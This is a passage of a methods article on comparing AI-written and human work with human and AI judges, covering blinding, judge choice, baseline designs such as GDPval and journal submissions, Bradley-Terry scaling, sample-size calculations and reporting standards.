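| Preferred the philosopher's essay | 35 | 15 |
| Share preferring the AI's essay | 30% | 70% |

The judges in this example are not prejudiced against AI. Half preferred the AI's essay and half preferred the human's, and 70% of each group then assumed that a human had written the essay they preferred. Because their preferences determined their guesses, the AI's win rate is 40 points lower among judges who recognised its essay than among those who didn't. The table would look the same if the judges were prejudiced and their guesses had determined their preferences.

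A medical trial shows how misleading this comparison can be. *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) studied women who had either a minor procedure meant to help them conceive or a sham version. The real procedure made no detectable difference to their chance of pregnancy. One group guessed which version they had received after learning whether they were pregnant. Of the 17 who had conceived, 14 guessed the real procedure, compared with 44 of the 119 who hadn't. In this group, 24% of the women who believed they had the real procedure were pregnant, compared with 2% of those who believed they had the sham. Their beliefs can't have caused this difference, because the pregnancies came first.

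According to *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects*, CONSORT stopped requiring trials to report whether blinding had succeeded because of this uncertainty about cause and effect. An essay team should still collect judges' guesses about which essays the AI wrote. If judges can't identify the AI's essays, prejudice against AI will affect both sides about equally. And if most of the judges who recognised the AI's essay preferred it anyway, prejudice against AI can't explain its win.

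To measure prejudice properly, the team has to control who judges believe wrote each piece. It could recruit a separate panel and assign true and false authorship labels at random, as Haverals and Martin did. The team would need to explain the false labels to those judges afterwards, and it should keep their verdicts out of the main result.

### When judges can recognise AI writing

In Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, five people who often used AI for writing or editing read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. They had no training or feedback, and the AI had paraphrased some of its articles or written them to sound more human, but their majority vote on whether each article was AI-written was wrong only once. Four people with little or no experience of using AI for writing read 60 of the articles and did about as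 well as guessing, though they were nearly as confident as the experienced readers.

The majority vote makes the individual readers look more reliable than they were. The average reader caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones. One reader caught almost everything by GPT-4o and Claude but only 5 of 30 articles by a newer model, o1-pro, and none of those it had written to sound human. Five readers are too few to show how common this skill is among people who use AI for writing.

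More recent results also vary with the readers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news articles and couldn't reliably distinguish AI from human writing. But in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), an informed reader identified 24 of 30 AI-written introductions to research papers, and all 30 when the model had instructions on how such introductions usually build their argument.

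People can also quickly learn to spot AI writing. Milička and colleagues showed pairs of texts to 254 Czech readers, and those who were told the right answer after each pair became significantly better at spotting the AI text. Without feedback, readers made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. A team should therefore hide the authorship of practice essays from judges and should not assume that a confident guess about authorship is correct.

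Philosophers who mark student essays in 2026 have probably read a lot of AI writing, so removing names may do little to hide the source from them. If three-quarters of the panel recognised the AI's essays and reacted as Haverals and Martin's readers did to true labels, the AI would lose between 5 and 6 percentage points, which could turn a win at 54% into a loss at 48%.

Excluding everyone who uses AI would remove many good judges and leave a panel with unusual opinions about AI. It would be better to ask judges how often they use AI for writing, test after the study whether they can identify AI writing in unrelated texts, and report results separately for those who can and those who can't. If most of the panel identified the AI's essays, the team should describe the study as "names removed" rather than "blind".

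Specialists may also recognise one another's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of them ever public, and it correctly named the reviewer 55% of the time. Philosophers haven't read nearly as much as a language model, but they may know a celebrated colleague's favourite examples and turns of phrase. They may then rate the essay higher because of the author's reputation. The final question should also ask judges to name any author they think they recognised.

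### Specialists, general readers or the intended audience

If the claim is that an AI matches leading philosophers, most judges should be specialists in the question, because they know its literature. But specialists are scarce and often belong to rival schools of thought. If all the judges think promises bind because of the expectations they create, an essay that defends another view may do badly even if its arguments are strong. The team should therefore recruit judges from several schools.

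General readers are easier to find and are suited to testing claims about what the public enjoys or finds helpful. They can also say whether an essay is clear to someone outside the field. But the team shouldn't average their judgments with those of trained readers, because the two groups differed so much over fiction.

Many works are written for an audience other than specialists. Civil servants should probably judge a policy memo, and a magazine's editors and readers should judge an essay written for it. These judges know what the work has to achieve, although they may reward what is familiar or immediately useful. An original philosophical paper may have no better audience than specialists, so they are the natural judges for the study of promises.

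Chakrabarty and colleagues had their MFA-trained writers judge as well, reasoning that good writers are also likely to be good readers. This is sensible when few people have the necessary skill, but writers who have competed against an AI may care which side wins. A study with enough specialists should use separate groups for writing and judging.

The team should also exclude an author's co-authors, supervisors and former students, along with anyone whose work the essay attacks. Employees of AI companies have an interest in the result, and so do philosophers who have publicly argued that AI can't do philosophy. Excluding everyone with an opinion about AI would leave hardly anyone, so the team could ask judges what they expect the study to find and recruit people with different expectations.

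Judges need some training in how to use the form. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers in which people assessed long texts by AI, and only around half gave the judges any guidelines. But training has limits. After three weeks of it, the team's own assistants answered yes-or-no questions about the papers, such as whether a paper stated how many judges it had used, and matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, or 0.51 after correcting for chance agreement. Philosophers judging whether an argument is deep will surely agree less than these assistants and researchers did.

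Two or three practice essays should be enough to show whether judges understand the questions and the scale. The team shouldn't train judges to agree about what good philosophy is, because they might then only repeat the team's opinion.

### How many judges per work, and what disagreement means

One judge per work isn't enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. About half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

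If a share $r$ of the variation in single scores reflects the works themselves, and judges' errors are independent, the share for an average of $k$ judges is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ at 0.5, this gives 0.75 for three judges, 0.83 for five and 0.91 for ten. Each further judge adds less than the one before, so three to five specialists per essay would be a reasonable compromise. Adding judges doesn't correct a prejudice or taste they all share.

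An average can also hide disagreement among judges, which may be the most interesting result. Suppose four judges all give one essay 3 out of 5, and give another two 5s and two 1s. Both average 3, but the first is probably competent and forgettable, while the second may have persuaded one school of philosophers and infuriated another. Ambitious philosophy often divides specialists, so the team should publish every score and report how many judges gave each work the top mark.

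Some disagreement between judges is only carelessness. To find out how much, the team could ask each judge to score one essay again several weeks later. If judges differ from their own earlier scores as much as they differ from each other, a split over an essay may reflect carelessness rather than a real difference of opinion. Discussion can help explain the remaining disagreements, but judges should submit their verdicts first, because a confident colleague can easily change a quieter one's mind.

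### Original authors as judges

Kirgis and colleagues recruited the most specialised judges possible. They found two teams that had each written a machine-learning paper but not yet released it, and gave an AI agent the central question from each paper. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and separate computing credits for experiments. Members of the two teams then reviewed its work as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

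The authors rejected both of the agent's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent did the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets. It abandoned its most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished both papers with more than half of its model budget unspent. Stronger models have appeared since, so the verdicts may no longer describe the best AI, but the method is still useful.

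The questions came from unpublished work, so the AI couldn't have seen the answers. The judges had spent months on the same problems and noticed things that an ordinary reviewer with a few hours might have missed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed one of the papers, recognised that it covered only part of what earlier researchers had done, and objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed methods to the conclusion that none could work. The judges also gave credit where they could, noting that the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

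The disadvantage is that the judges knew an AI had written the papers. They might also have undervalued approaches to the question that differed from the one they had chosen. The judges co-authored the evaluation, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

These biases probably don't explain such low scores, because the reviewers identified specific faults and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. In a close contest, however, knowing who wrote each paper could easily decide the result. The study had no human baseline either, and a team of human researchers might also have produced a poor paper in six days.

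A philosophy study could keep the benefits of having the person who supplied the question judge the answers, while avoiding some of the drawbacks. A philosopher with an unpublished paper on promises would supply the question, and the AI and another specialist would each write an essay on it. The philosopher would then judge both essays with the names removed, as would several specialists who had never worked on that exact question. If the philosopher disliked both essays but the other judges admired them, a likely reason would be the philosopher's attachment to the approach in the unpublished paper.

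### Why AI judges need validation

AI judges are cheap and their attention doesn't lapse, but removing authors' names doesn't hide authorship from them, because they can recognise AI writing and many human authors. They can also react to labels more strongly than people do. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. The models were more willing to choose GPT-4's failed attempt to write without the letter "e" when it was labelled as Queneau's, and one praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'".

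Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI systems review 150 real conference submissions and changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. The systems also disagreed about the papers themselves. When the statement said the authors had used no AI, average ratings ranged from 3.95 to 8.43 out of 10, depending on the system. The systems' rankings correlated at between 0.15 and 0.66, so a team could change its result by choosing a different AI judge.

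Without labels, the bias may go the other way. Leysen and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI reviewers rated AI-written papers above human ones and AI judges favoured their own writing. These biases could partly cancel out, but finding out would require comparing the AI's verdicts with those of human experts.

Comparisons of AI judges with human experts have had mixed results. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), an AI judge ranked patent drafts much as a patent attorney did on some aspects of quality but not on others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an AI's marks for written legal judgments from a Polish qualifying exam differed substantially from the examiners'.

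*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found better agreement between AI judges and experts. Five experts judged a sample of the AI judges' cases without seeing the AI judges' decisions. The AI judges agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. But some of the decisions were narrow, such as whether an answer matched a published formula.

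*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) tested a task closer to judging the quality of an essay. GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of research reports, and five experts judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. This is encouraging, but the uncertainty range for the 68% is wide, from 54% to 80%. AI produced every report, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.5 would treat human and AI work equally.

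To validate an AI judge for the study of promises, the team would need specialists to assess a random sample of the same essays without seeing the AI's verdicts. It would then compare the AI's agreement with the specialists to the specialists' agreement with each other, separately for each dimension and for human and AI essays. The sample should include enough outstanding essays to show whether the AI can tell them from merely good ones. In a study with only a few dozen essays, this would take nearly as many expert judgements as the study itself, so the team might as well have experts judge all the essays instead.

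## Three baseline designs and the sample sizes they need

A team that has chosen its claim and its judges still needs human works to compare with the AI's. It can commission new ones, submit the AI's work to the ordinary selection process of a journal or prize, or collect works by people of different standing and see where the AI's work ranks among them.

### Design A: a commissioned contest

In a commissioned contest, experts and the AI answer the same new briefs, and other experts compare the results without knowing who produced them. The largest example is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and journalism. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they ran it:

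1. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and a record of promotion and recognition. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten got through, and those who did had 14 years' experience on average.
2. Each professional turned a piece of real work into a brief, with any reference files, and supplied a finished piece of work to go with it. Other experts reviewed each brief at least three times. This produced 1,320 tasks, of which 220 form the public set.
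3. Each AI model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times.
4. Experts from the same occupation saw the brief and the unlabelled results and ranked them. Three experts judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.

This design supports a preference claim about people like the participants, doing tasks like the ones they were given. In GDPval, the participants are experienced professionals and the tasks are precisely specified jobs that take them about seven hours.

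Judging can cost more than the human work. A GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation, and a review took 109 minutes, worth $86. At those rates, the 220 human works would cost about $79,000, and the 1,980 comparisons for a single model would cost about $170,000. The ratio of judging costs to human work costs may be lower than this, since the review time comes from each expert's first look at a task and later looks are probably quicker. People this experienced earn more than the median, which would raise both costs.

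#### GDPval's results

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. (Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which doesn't fit that figure.) By April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These percentages count every tie as a success for the AI, so an AI as good as the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would "win or tie" 60% of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, counts only wins by default, which would give each of those professionals 40%. Counting a tie as half a win would give each of them 50%.

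The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% is far too large for ties to explain. But OpenAI gave no margins of error with the April scores and didn't say how many experts had judged the work, so a reader can't tell whether the ordinary GPT-5.5 really did better than GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version that scored 82.3%.

Later results mostly left out the comparison with people. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 points on a different measure, GDPval-AA, which is run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It uses the same 220 tasks, but AI judges compare the models' work with other models' work. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, and the top 15 entries were all models. An unofficial account, systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, puts professionals' work at about 1,000 points on the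 June version of the scale. If that is right, AI judges rate the models' work far above professionals' work, but the 1,000-point figure would need checking against human experts before it could serve as a human baseline.

#### How a contest goes wrong

Contests usually fail because the human side is weaker than the claim implies, or because the judges reward something other than what the team cares about. The first problem is less serious in GDPval than in most studies, since the human works came from real jobs, but the second is harder to dismiss. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. A longer prompt with instructions to check its pages removed the squares. Together with some other changes to the set-up, that prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points, a gain that had little to do with how well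 it understood law or nursing.

Clues in the models' work also weakened the blinding. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The team had removed the models' names from file names but had not edited the content.

Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues also showed other experts a sample of GPT-5's losing works. In 23% of the ratings, these experts judged the model's work better than the professional's. In about 29%, they judged it unfit for use, and in about a tenth of those, catastrophic. Most often, they judged it usable but not as good as the professional's. A philosophy contest could ask for the same kind of second opinion on the essays that lost.

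GDPval's briefs also spelled out most of what was wanted. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the briefs to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out what was wanted. Models also did best on tasks that take people under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. A large part of leading thinkers' work is choosing a good question and spending months on it, so a contest with fixed briefs will miss some of what they do.

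### Design B: an existing selection process

Journals and prizes already pay the cost of finding judges who care about the outcome. A team can submit AI-written papers and compare their acceptance rate with that of everyone else's:

1. Ask the journal's editors for consent, and agree who will know which papers are the AI's. A managing editor could keep the list, so that the editors who handle the papers and the referees who read them don't see it.
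2. Fix the number of submissions in advance and register it publicly.
3. Write each paper without choosing among drafts by hand, or record how many drafts were discarded and who chose.
4. Follow the journal's ordinary rules on length, anonymity and resubmission.
5. Tell the editors and referees afterwards, and withdraw or label any accepted paper as they prefer.
6. Report every attempt, including the papers that editors rejected without sending to referees.

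Consent matters because referees are usually unpaid. If 20 of 40 submissions go to referees, and two referees spend five hours each on each of those papers, the study uses 200 hours of their time. At the $119 an hour used earlier, that time is worth about $24,000. The team doesn't pay for it, so its own costs are small, but the results may take a year or more.

This design supports a claim such as "This system's papers got into this journal at twice the usual rate." The judges apply a standard that the profession already respects, and they don't have to fill in a separate study form. But the comparison group is everyone who submits, including graduate students and amateurs. If a journal accepts 5% of all papers and 30% of those by well-known philosophers, an AI with a 10% acceptance rate has twice the overall rate but only a third of the rate for well-known philosophers. If the editors record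 acceptance rates by career stage, the team should ask for them.

#### Why one acceptance proves little

Suppose a journal accepts 5% of submissions, and an AI's papers are merely average, so that each has a 5% chance. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in 40 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} = 0.87$$

A team that made 40 submissions with an average system would have an 87% chance of at least one acceptance, which it could announce without mentioning the rejections.

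A question on the forecasting site Manifold Markets, *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write an original article*, shows how much the rules matter. To count, the article must be at least 3,000 words, and one of 26 listed philosophy journals must accept it after blind review. Nobody may suggest even the topic to the AI. Papers that are largely mathematical or empirical, or that rely on a trick, don't count. These conditions are demanding, but the AI may make as many attempts as it likes, as long as it has only one paper under review at each journal at a time.

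If all 26 journals considered unsolicited papers and each took four months to decide, the AI could make 78 attempts a year. Even a system with a 1% chance of acceptance per attempt, a fifth of the average author's chance in the example above, would have a 54% chance of at least one acceptance within a year. Whether AI can ever get a paper accepted is a reasonable question, but an acceptance would be little evidence of how good its papers usually are.

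Out of 40 submissions, a system with the average acceptance rate of 5% would get two acceptances on average, and five or more only about 5% of the time. Five acceptances would be reasonable evidence that the AI's papers do better than the average submission. Forty rejections would be weaker evidence that they do worse, because the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a system whose true rate is 10%, double the average, the team needs about 150 submissions. Few journals would agree to take that many, so the team would probably have to use several journals and compare each paper's result with its journal's acceptance rate.

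### Design C: a graded set of human works

The third design produces a scale with human works at several levels and finds the AI's place on it:

1. Collect works by students, professionals and acclaimed authors, about 20 from each group. They should be new or unpublished, of similar length, and on the same questions if possible.
2. Have the AI produce about 20 works under the same brief.
3. Give judges pairs drawn from the whole collection, including pairs in which both works are human.
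4. Calculate each work's position from the judges' choices.
5. Check that the human groups come out in the expected order.
6. Report where the AI's works fall, with a margin of error.

The result can support a statement like "The model's stories fall between those of writing students and those of published novelists." This is more informative than a win rate against one group because it shows how much the AI would have to improve to match the next group. Judges also read many pairs with no AI work in them, so they have less reason to assume they are always comparing a person with an AI.

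If each of the 80 works appears in 20 comparisons, the judges make 800 comparisons in total. At an hour and a half per comparison and $119 an hour, judging essays would cost about $143,000. A fee of $500 for each of the 60 human works would add $30,000, though acclaimed authors may want much more. If the team keeps the works secret, it can reuse the collection for later models and spread the cost over several studies.

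#### The Bradley-Terry scale

The standard way to turn comparisons into a scale is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each work $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that judges prefer work $i$ to work $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Rearranging this gives

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, that a judge prefers one work to the other, and it equals the difference in their strengths. A 50% preference means a difference of 0, a 62% preference means $\log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49$, and an 82.7% preference means 1.56. A program finds the strengths that make the judges' choices most probable. Since only differences matter, the team has to fix one point, for example by setting the students' average to 0.

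The two percentages come from the experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon, who preferred human writing to the prompted AI's 82.7% of the time and the fine-tuned AI's writing to human writing 62% of the time. If we put the human writers at 0, the prompted AI is at −1.56 and the fine-tuned AI is at +0.49, a difference of 2.05. From that difference, the model predicts that judges would prefer the fine-tuned AI's writing to the prompted AI's about 89% of the time, although nobody compared the two directly.

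That prediction assumes that both versions faced equally good human writing, which is only roughly true because the fine-tuned models imitated only some of the authors. It also uses majority decisions, which exaggerate the difference between the versions. The individual votes, 73% and 58%, correspond to log-odds of 0.99 and 0.32 in opposite directions, a change of only 1.31, so the team should fit the model to individual votes.

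On a graded set, differences add up across groups. Suppose judges prefer professionals' essays to students' 70% of the time, a log-odds difference of 0.85, and acclaimed authors' essays to professionals' 60% of the time, a difference of 0.41. The acclaimed authors should then be about 1.25 above the students and win 78% of comparisons with them. An AI 1.0 above the students would fall between the professionals and the acclaimed authors. If judges preferred the acclaimed authors' essays to the students' only 65% of the time, a single scale wouldn't describe their preferences well. They might value clarity in one comparison and ambition in another.

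Artificial Analysis uses the same statistical model for GDPval-AA. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* counts a tie as half a win for each side and fixes the score of one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. Scores are in Elo points, the unit used in chess ratings, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 266 points, which means it should win about 82% of their comparisons. The second-placed model was 9 points behind Opus 5.5, and each score has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the order at the top is uncertain.

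Two of the company's methods would also suit a study with human judges. After an initial round, it mostly pairs works with similar ratings. A comparison tells us most when either side could win, and one with a 90% favourite carries only about a third as much information as an even one. For another of its tests, AA-Briefcase, the company also allows for unreliable judging with a method called Crowd-BT. In its usual form, if the Bradley-Terry probability is $s$ and a judge reports the right preference with probability $\eta$, the chance of seeing that preference is

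$$\eta s + (1-\eta)(1-s)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.9, a true 80% preference would appear as 74%. Careless judges therefore make works look closer in quality than they are, which could make a real gap between an AI and an acclaimed author look like a tie.

The most common weakness of a graded set is that its levels are estimated too imprecisely to place the AI between them. Works within each group vary a great deal. Suppose their strengths have a standard deviation of 1, so that an essay one standard deviation above its group's average beats an average one 73% of the time. With 20 authors per group, the gap between two group averages then has a margin of error of at least 0.62, which is larger than the 0.41 gap between professionals and acclaimed authors in the example. Extra comparisons would measure the strength of these essays more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether another 20 acclaimed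 authors would have done better or worse. Reducing the margin to 0.2 would take about 190 authors in each group.

### How many comparisons can show equality

To claim that judges have no important preference, the team needs an equivalence test, and the margin largely determines the size of the study. If the true preference is exactly 50%, the number of independent comparisons needed for an 80% chance of success is

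$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the margin, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options. The 1.645 comes from the 90% confidence interval, which has to fit inside the margin. The 1.282 allows a 10% chance that the interval extends past the margin on each side, for a total failure chance of 20%.

A margin of 10 points, meaning the true preference lies between 40% and 60%, requires about 214 comparisons. A margin of 5 points requires about 857, because halving the margin quadruples the number. Ties lower these numbers. If judges call a fifth of the pairs equal and the team counts each tie as half a win, 171 comparisons are enough for the 10-point margin.

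These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the two sides are exactly equal. If judges really choose the AI's work 53% of the time, 214 comparisons have only about a 64% chance of showing that the preference lies within 10 points of 50%. At 55%, the chance falls to about 42%. A team that expects a small difference needs more comparisons.

The comparisons also have to be independent, and several from the same judge are not. One judge may like the orderly style of AI essays and choose them repeatedly, while another recognises the style and marks it down. If each judge makes $m$ comparisons and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the team has to multiply the number of comparisons by

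$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With ten comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it means that judges' personal rates of choosing the AI vary with a standard deviation of about 16 points. For the 10-point margin, the numbers are:

| Comparisons per judge | Multiplier | Comparisons needed | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 214 | 214 |
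| 5 | 1.4 | 300 | 60 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 407 | 41 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 621 | 32 |
| 30 | 3.9 | 835 | 28 |

As each judge reads more essays, the number of judges needed falls more and more slowly. Even if every judge could read thousands of essays, the team would need at least 22 judges. For essays, ten comparisons per judge seems a sensible compromise, since that already means reading 20 essays.

### Why more judges can't replace authors and briefs

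If ten philosophers each wrote one essay and 1,000 judges compared the essays with the AI's, the study would measure very precisely how those ten essays compare. But a different ten philosophers might have written much better essays, and adding judges wouldn't reveal that. Adding judges also can't make up for having too few briefs. If every essay answers the same question about promises, the study can't show how the AI would have done on a question about punishment.

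For a claim about philosophers and philosophical questions in general, the squared standard error of the AI's average preference share is roughly

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{B} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{N}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $J$ are the numbers of human authors, briefs and judges, and $N$ is the total number of comparisons. The first three $\sigma$ terms measure how much the AI's share varies from author to author, brief to brief and judge to judge, and $\sigma_E$ measures the remaining variation between single comparisons. More judges reduce the last two parts of the sum and leave the first two untouched.

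GDPval has enough tasks to support its overall score but not claims about single occupations. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 points. If the nine comparisons on each task always gave the same result, there would be only 220 independent results, and the margin would be about 7 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two. Each occupation has only five public tasks, so a claim that a model matches lawyers or editors could be wrong by tens of points, no matter how many experts compared the work.

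Jaffe and Sherburn had the same difficulty with AI research, because repeated runs of each model couldn't make up for having only eight tasks.

A statistical model can estimate these kinds of variation together. One suitable form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \mu + a_{\text{author}} + b_{\text{brief}} + c_{\text{judge}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a particular judge prefers the AI's essay to a particular author's on a particular brief. The overall advantage of the AI is $\mu$. Each author has a term $a$, which is low for someone whose essays usually beat the AI's. The term $b$ is high for a brief that suits the AI, and $c$ is high for a judge who tends to like its work. The program treats the authors, briefs and judges as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each group varies. When only a few authors took part and they differed widely, the margin of error on $\mu$ grows accordingly.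 A simple count of votes would hide this.

The program can separate the terms only if the study mixes authors, judges and briefs. If each author answers one brief and nobody else answers it, the program can't tell whether a poor result is due to the author or the brief. Several authors should answer each brief, and each author should answer at least two. Each judge should see many authors and briefs. The AI should also write a new essay for each comparison with a human essay. If the same AI essay is used in every comparison on a brief, an unusually good one will make the brief look easy for the AI.

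The equivalence margin is a share, while $\mu$ is in log-odds, so the team should convert the result into an average share across authors, briefs and judges before comparing it with the margin. With only three or four briefs, the software's estimate of how much briefs vary will be little better than a guess.

### A philosophy study from claim to decision

The imagined study of promises had 40 philosophers, 20 judges and one question. One question can't support a claim about philosophy, or even about ethics, so the team broadens it to 20 new questions in ethics, with promises as one of them. It writes down this claim:

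> In blind comparisons, ethicists choose the model's essays as often as essays by philosophers who publish in ethics, to within 10 percentage points.

The reference population is philosophers with at least two articles on ethics in the past ten years. The team recruits 40 of them. Each philosopher chooses the two questions closest to their own work from the set of 20 and writes an essay of about 3,000 words on each, with at most four philosophers per question. That makes 80 human essays, and the model writes a matching essay for each.

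The team starts from 214 comparisons. With ten per judge and a correlation of 0.1, it needs 407 comparisons and 41 judges. That would be enough if these authors and questions were the only ones that mattered. To allow for their variation, the team assumes that the model's share has a standard deviation of 10 points between authors, each represented by two essays, and 5 points between questions. These are guesses, and a small pilot would improve them. The standard error has to be 3.4 points or less for an 80% chance of success, so the total in this table has to be below 11.7:

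| Contribution to the squared standard error | 40 authors, 20 questions, 64 judges | 10 authors, 5 questions, 64 judges | 10 authors, 5 questions, unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 2.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Questions | 1.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Judges | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Single comparisons | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Total | 11.0 | 22.2 | 15.0 |
| Standard error, in points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Chance of showing equality if it is true | 83% | 37% | 65% |

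The first plan works with 64 judges who each make ten comparisons, 640 in all, so that eight judges compare each pair. No judge sees two pairs on the same question, so judges are less likely to notice that the model's essays on a question resemble each other. The smaller study would fail more often than not, and adding judges could not raise its chance of success to 80%.

The essays cost about $571,000, as in the earlier estimate. At the same hourly rate, an hour and a half of judging for each comparison adds about $114,000, for a total of $685,000. If the team can't raise that much, narrowing the claim would be better than making the same claim with fewer authors. The team could, for example, test only whether these judges prefer the model's essays to those of ten named philosophers, and state that the result applies only to those ten.

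Before anyone reads an essay, the team publishes its decision rule. The rule uses the 90% confidence interval for the model's average share, counting ties as half. If the standard error turns out as planned, the interval extends about 5.5 points on each side, and the possible results are:

| Model's share of the judges' choices | 90% interval | What the team will say |
|---|---|---|
| Above 65.5% | Entirely above 60% | Judges preferred the model's essays by more than the margin |
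| 54.5% to 65.5% | Starts above 40% and extends past 60% | The model's essays did at least as well, within the margin, and may have done much better |
| 45.5% to 54.5% | Entirely between 40% and 60% | Judges chose the two sides equally often, to within 10 points |
| 34.5% to 45.5% | Starts below 40% and ends above it | The study hasn't shown equality |
| Below 34.5% | Entirely below 40% | Judges preferred the philosophers' essays by more than the margin |

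If authors or questions vary more than the team assumed, the interval will be wider and a narrower range of results will count as equality. The rule still works because it depends on the interval, not the planned percentages. Judges also say whether each essay deserves publication in a good ethics journal, and the team will report those figures for both sides whichever row applies.

A success would not show that the model matches leading philosophers, because the 10-point margin may be as wide as the gap between leading philosophers and ordinary published ones. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about four times as many authors, questions and judges (160, 80 and 256), at a cost of about $2.7 million. A study of leading philosophers would also have to recruit all its authors from that group, and there may not be 160 of them.

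## Reporting the result and using it in forecasts

If the team runs its $685,000 study and the judges choose the model's essays 51% of the time, a newspaper might announce that AI has matched the philosophers, and a forecaster might count a milestone as reached. To check either claim, a reader needs to know who the philosophers and judges were and how they worked, so the team has to publish those facts with the result.

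### What the report has to contain

The most useful checklist comes from another field. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A weak human baseline in such a test makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a study of essays, it makes the model look more brilliant than it is, so readers need much the same information. STREAM sets a minimum for each item and a higher standard for full credit:

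| Item | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Number and qualifications | How the team recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Human performance | A summary figure, such as the average | Margin of error, reasons for choosing that figure, and differences from the AI's test |
| Human working conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually taken, and any problems |
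| No human baseline | The reason | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| Substitute for a human baseline | Another comparison that helps readers interpret the score | Why it is a fair comparison, and its main uncertainties |
| Judges | Qualifications and affiliations | Number, recruitment and training |
| Judging | Instructions, and whether the judges knew who wrote what | Judges per work, and how the team settled disagreements |
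| Agreement between judges | Whether it was high | A statistic, or an explanation of why none is suitable |

All of this has to be in the report itself. A developer who takes a human score from somebody else's paper gets no credit for details that appear only in that paper. This is a good rule because few readers would look up the paper and notice, for example, that the people had taken a shorter test than the AI.

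STREAM recognises two main reasons for omitting a human baseline. The comparison may be infeasible because of cost, the law or safety, or it may be uninformative, for example because weaker models have already far outscored the experts. A study of essays can reasonably cite cost, but the second reason is harder to accept because a team whose model has outscored one group of writers can recruit a better group.

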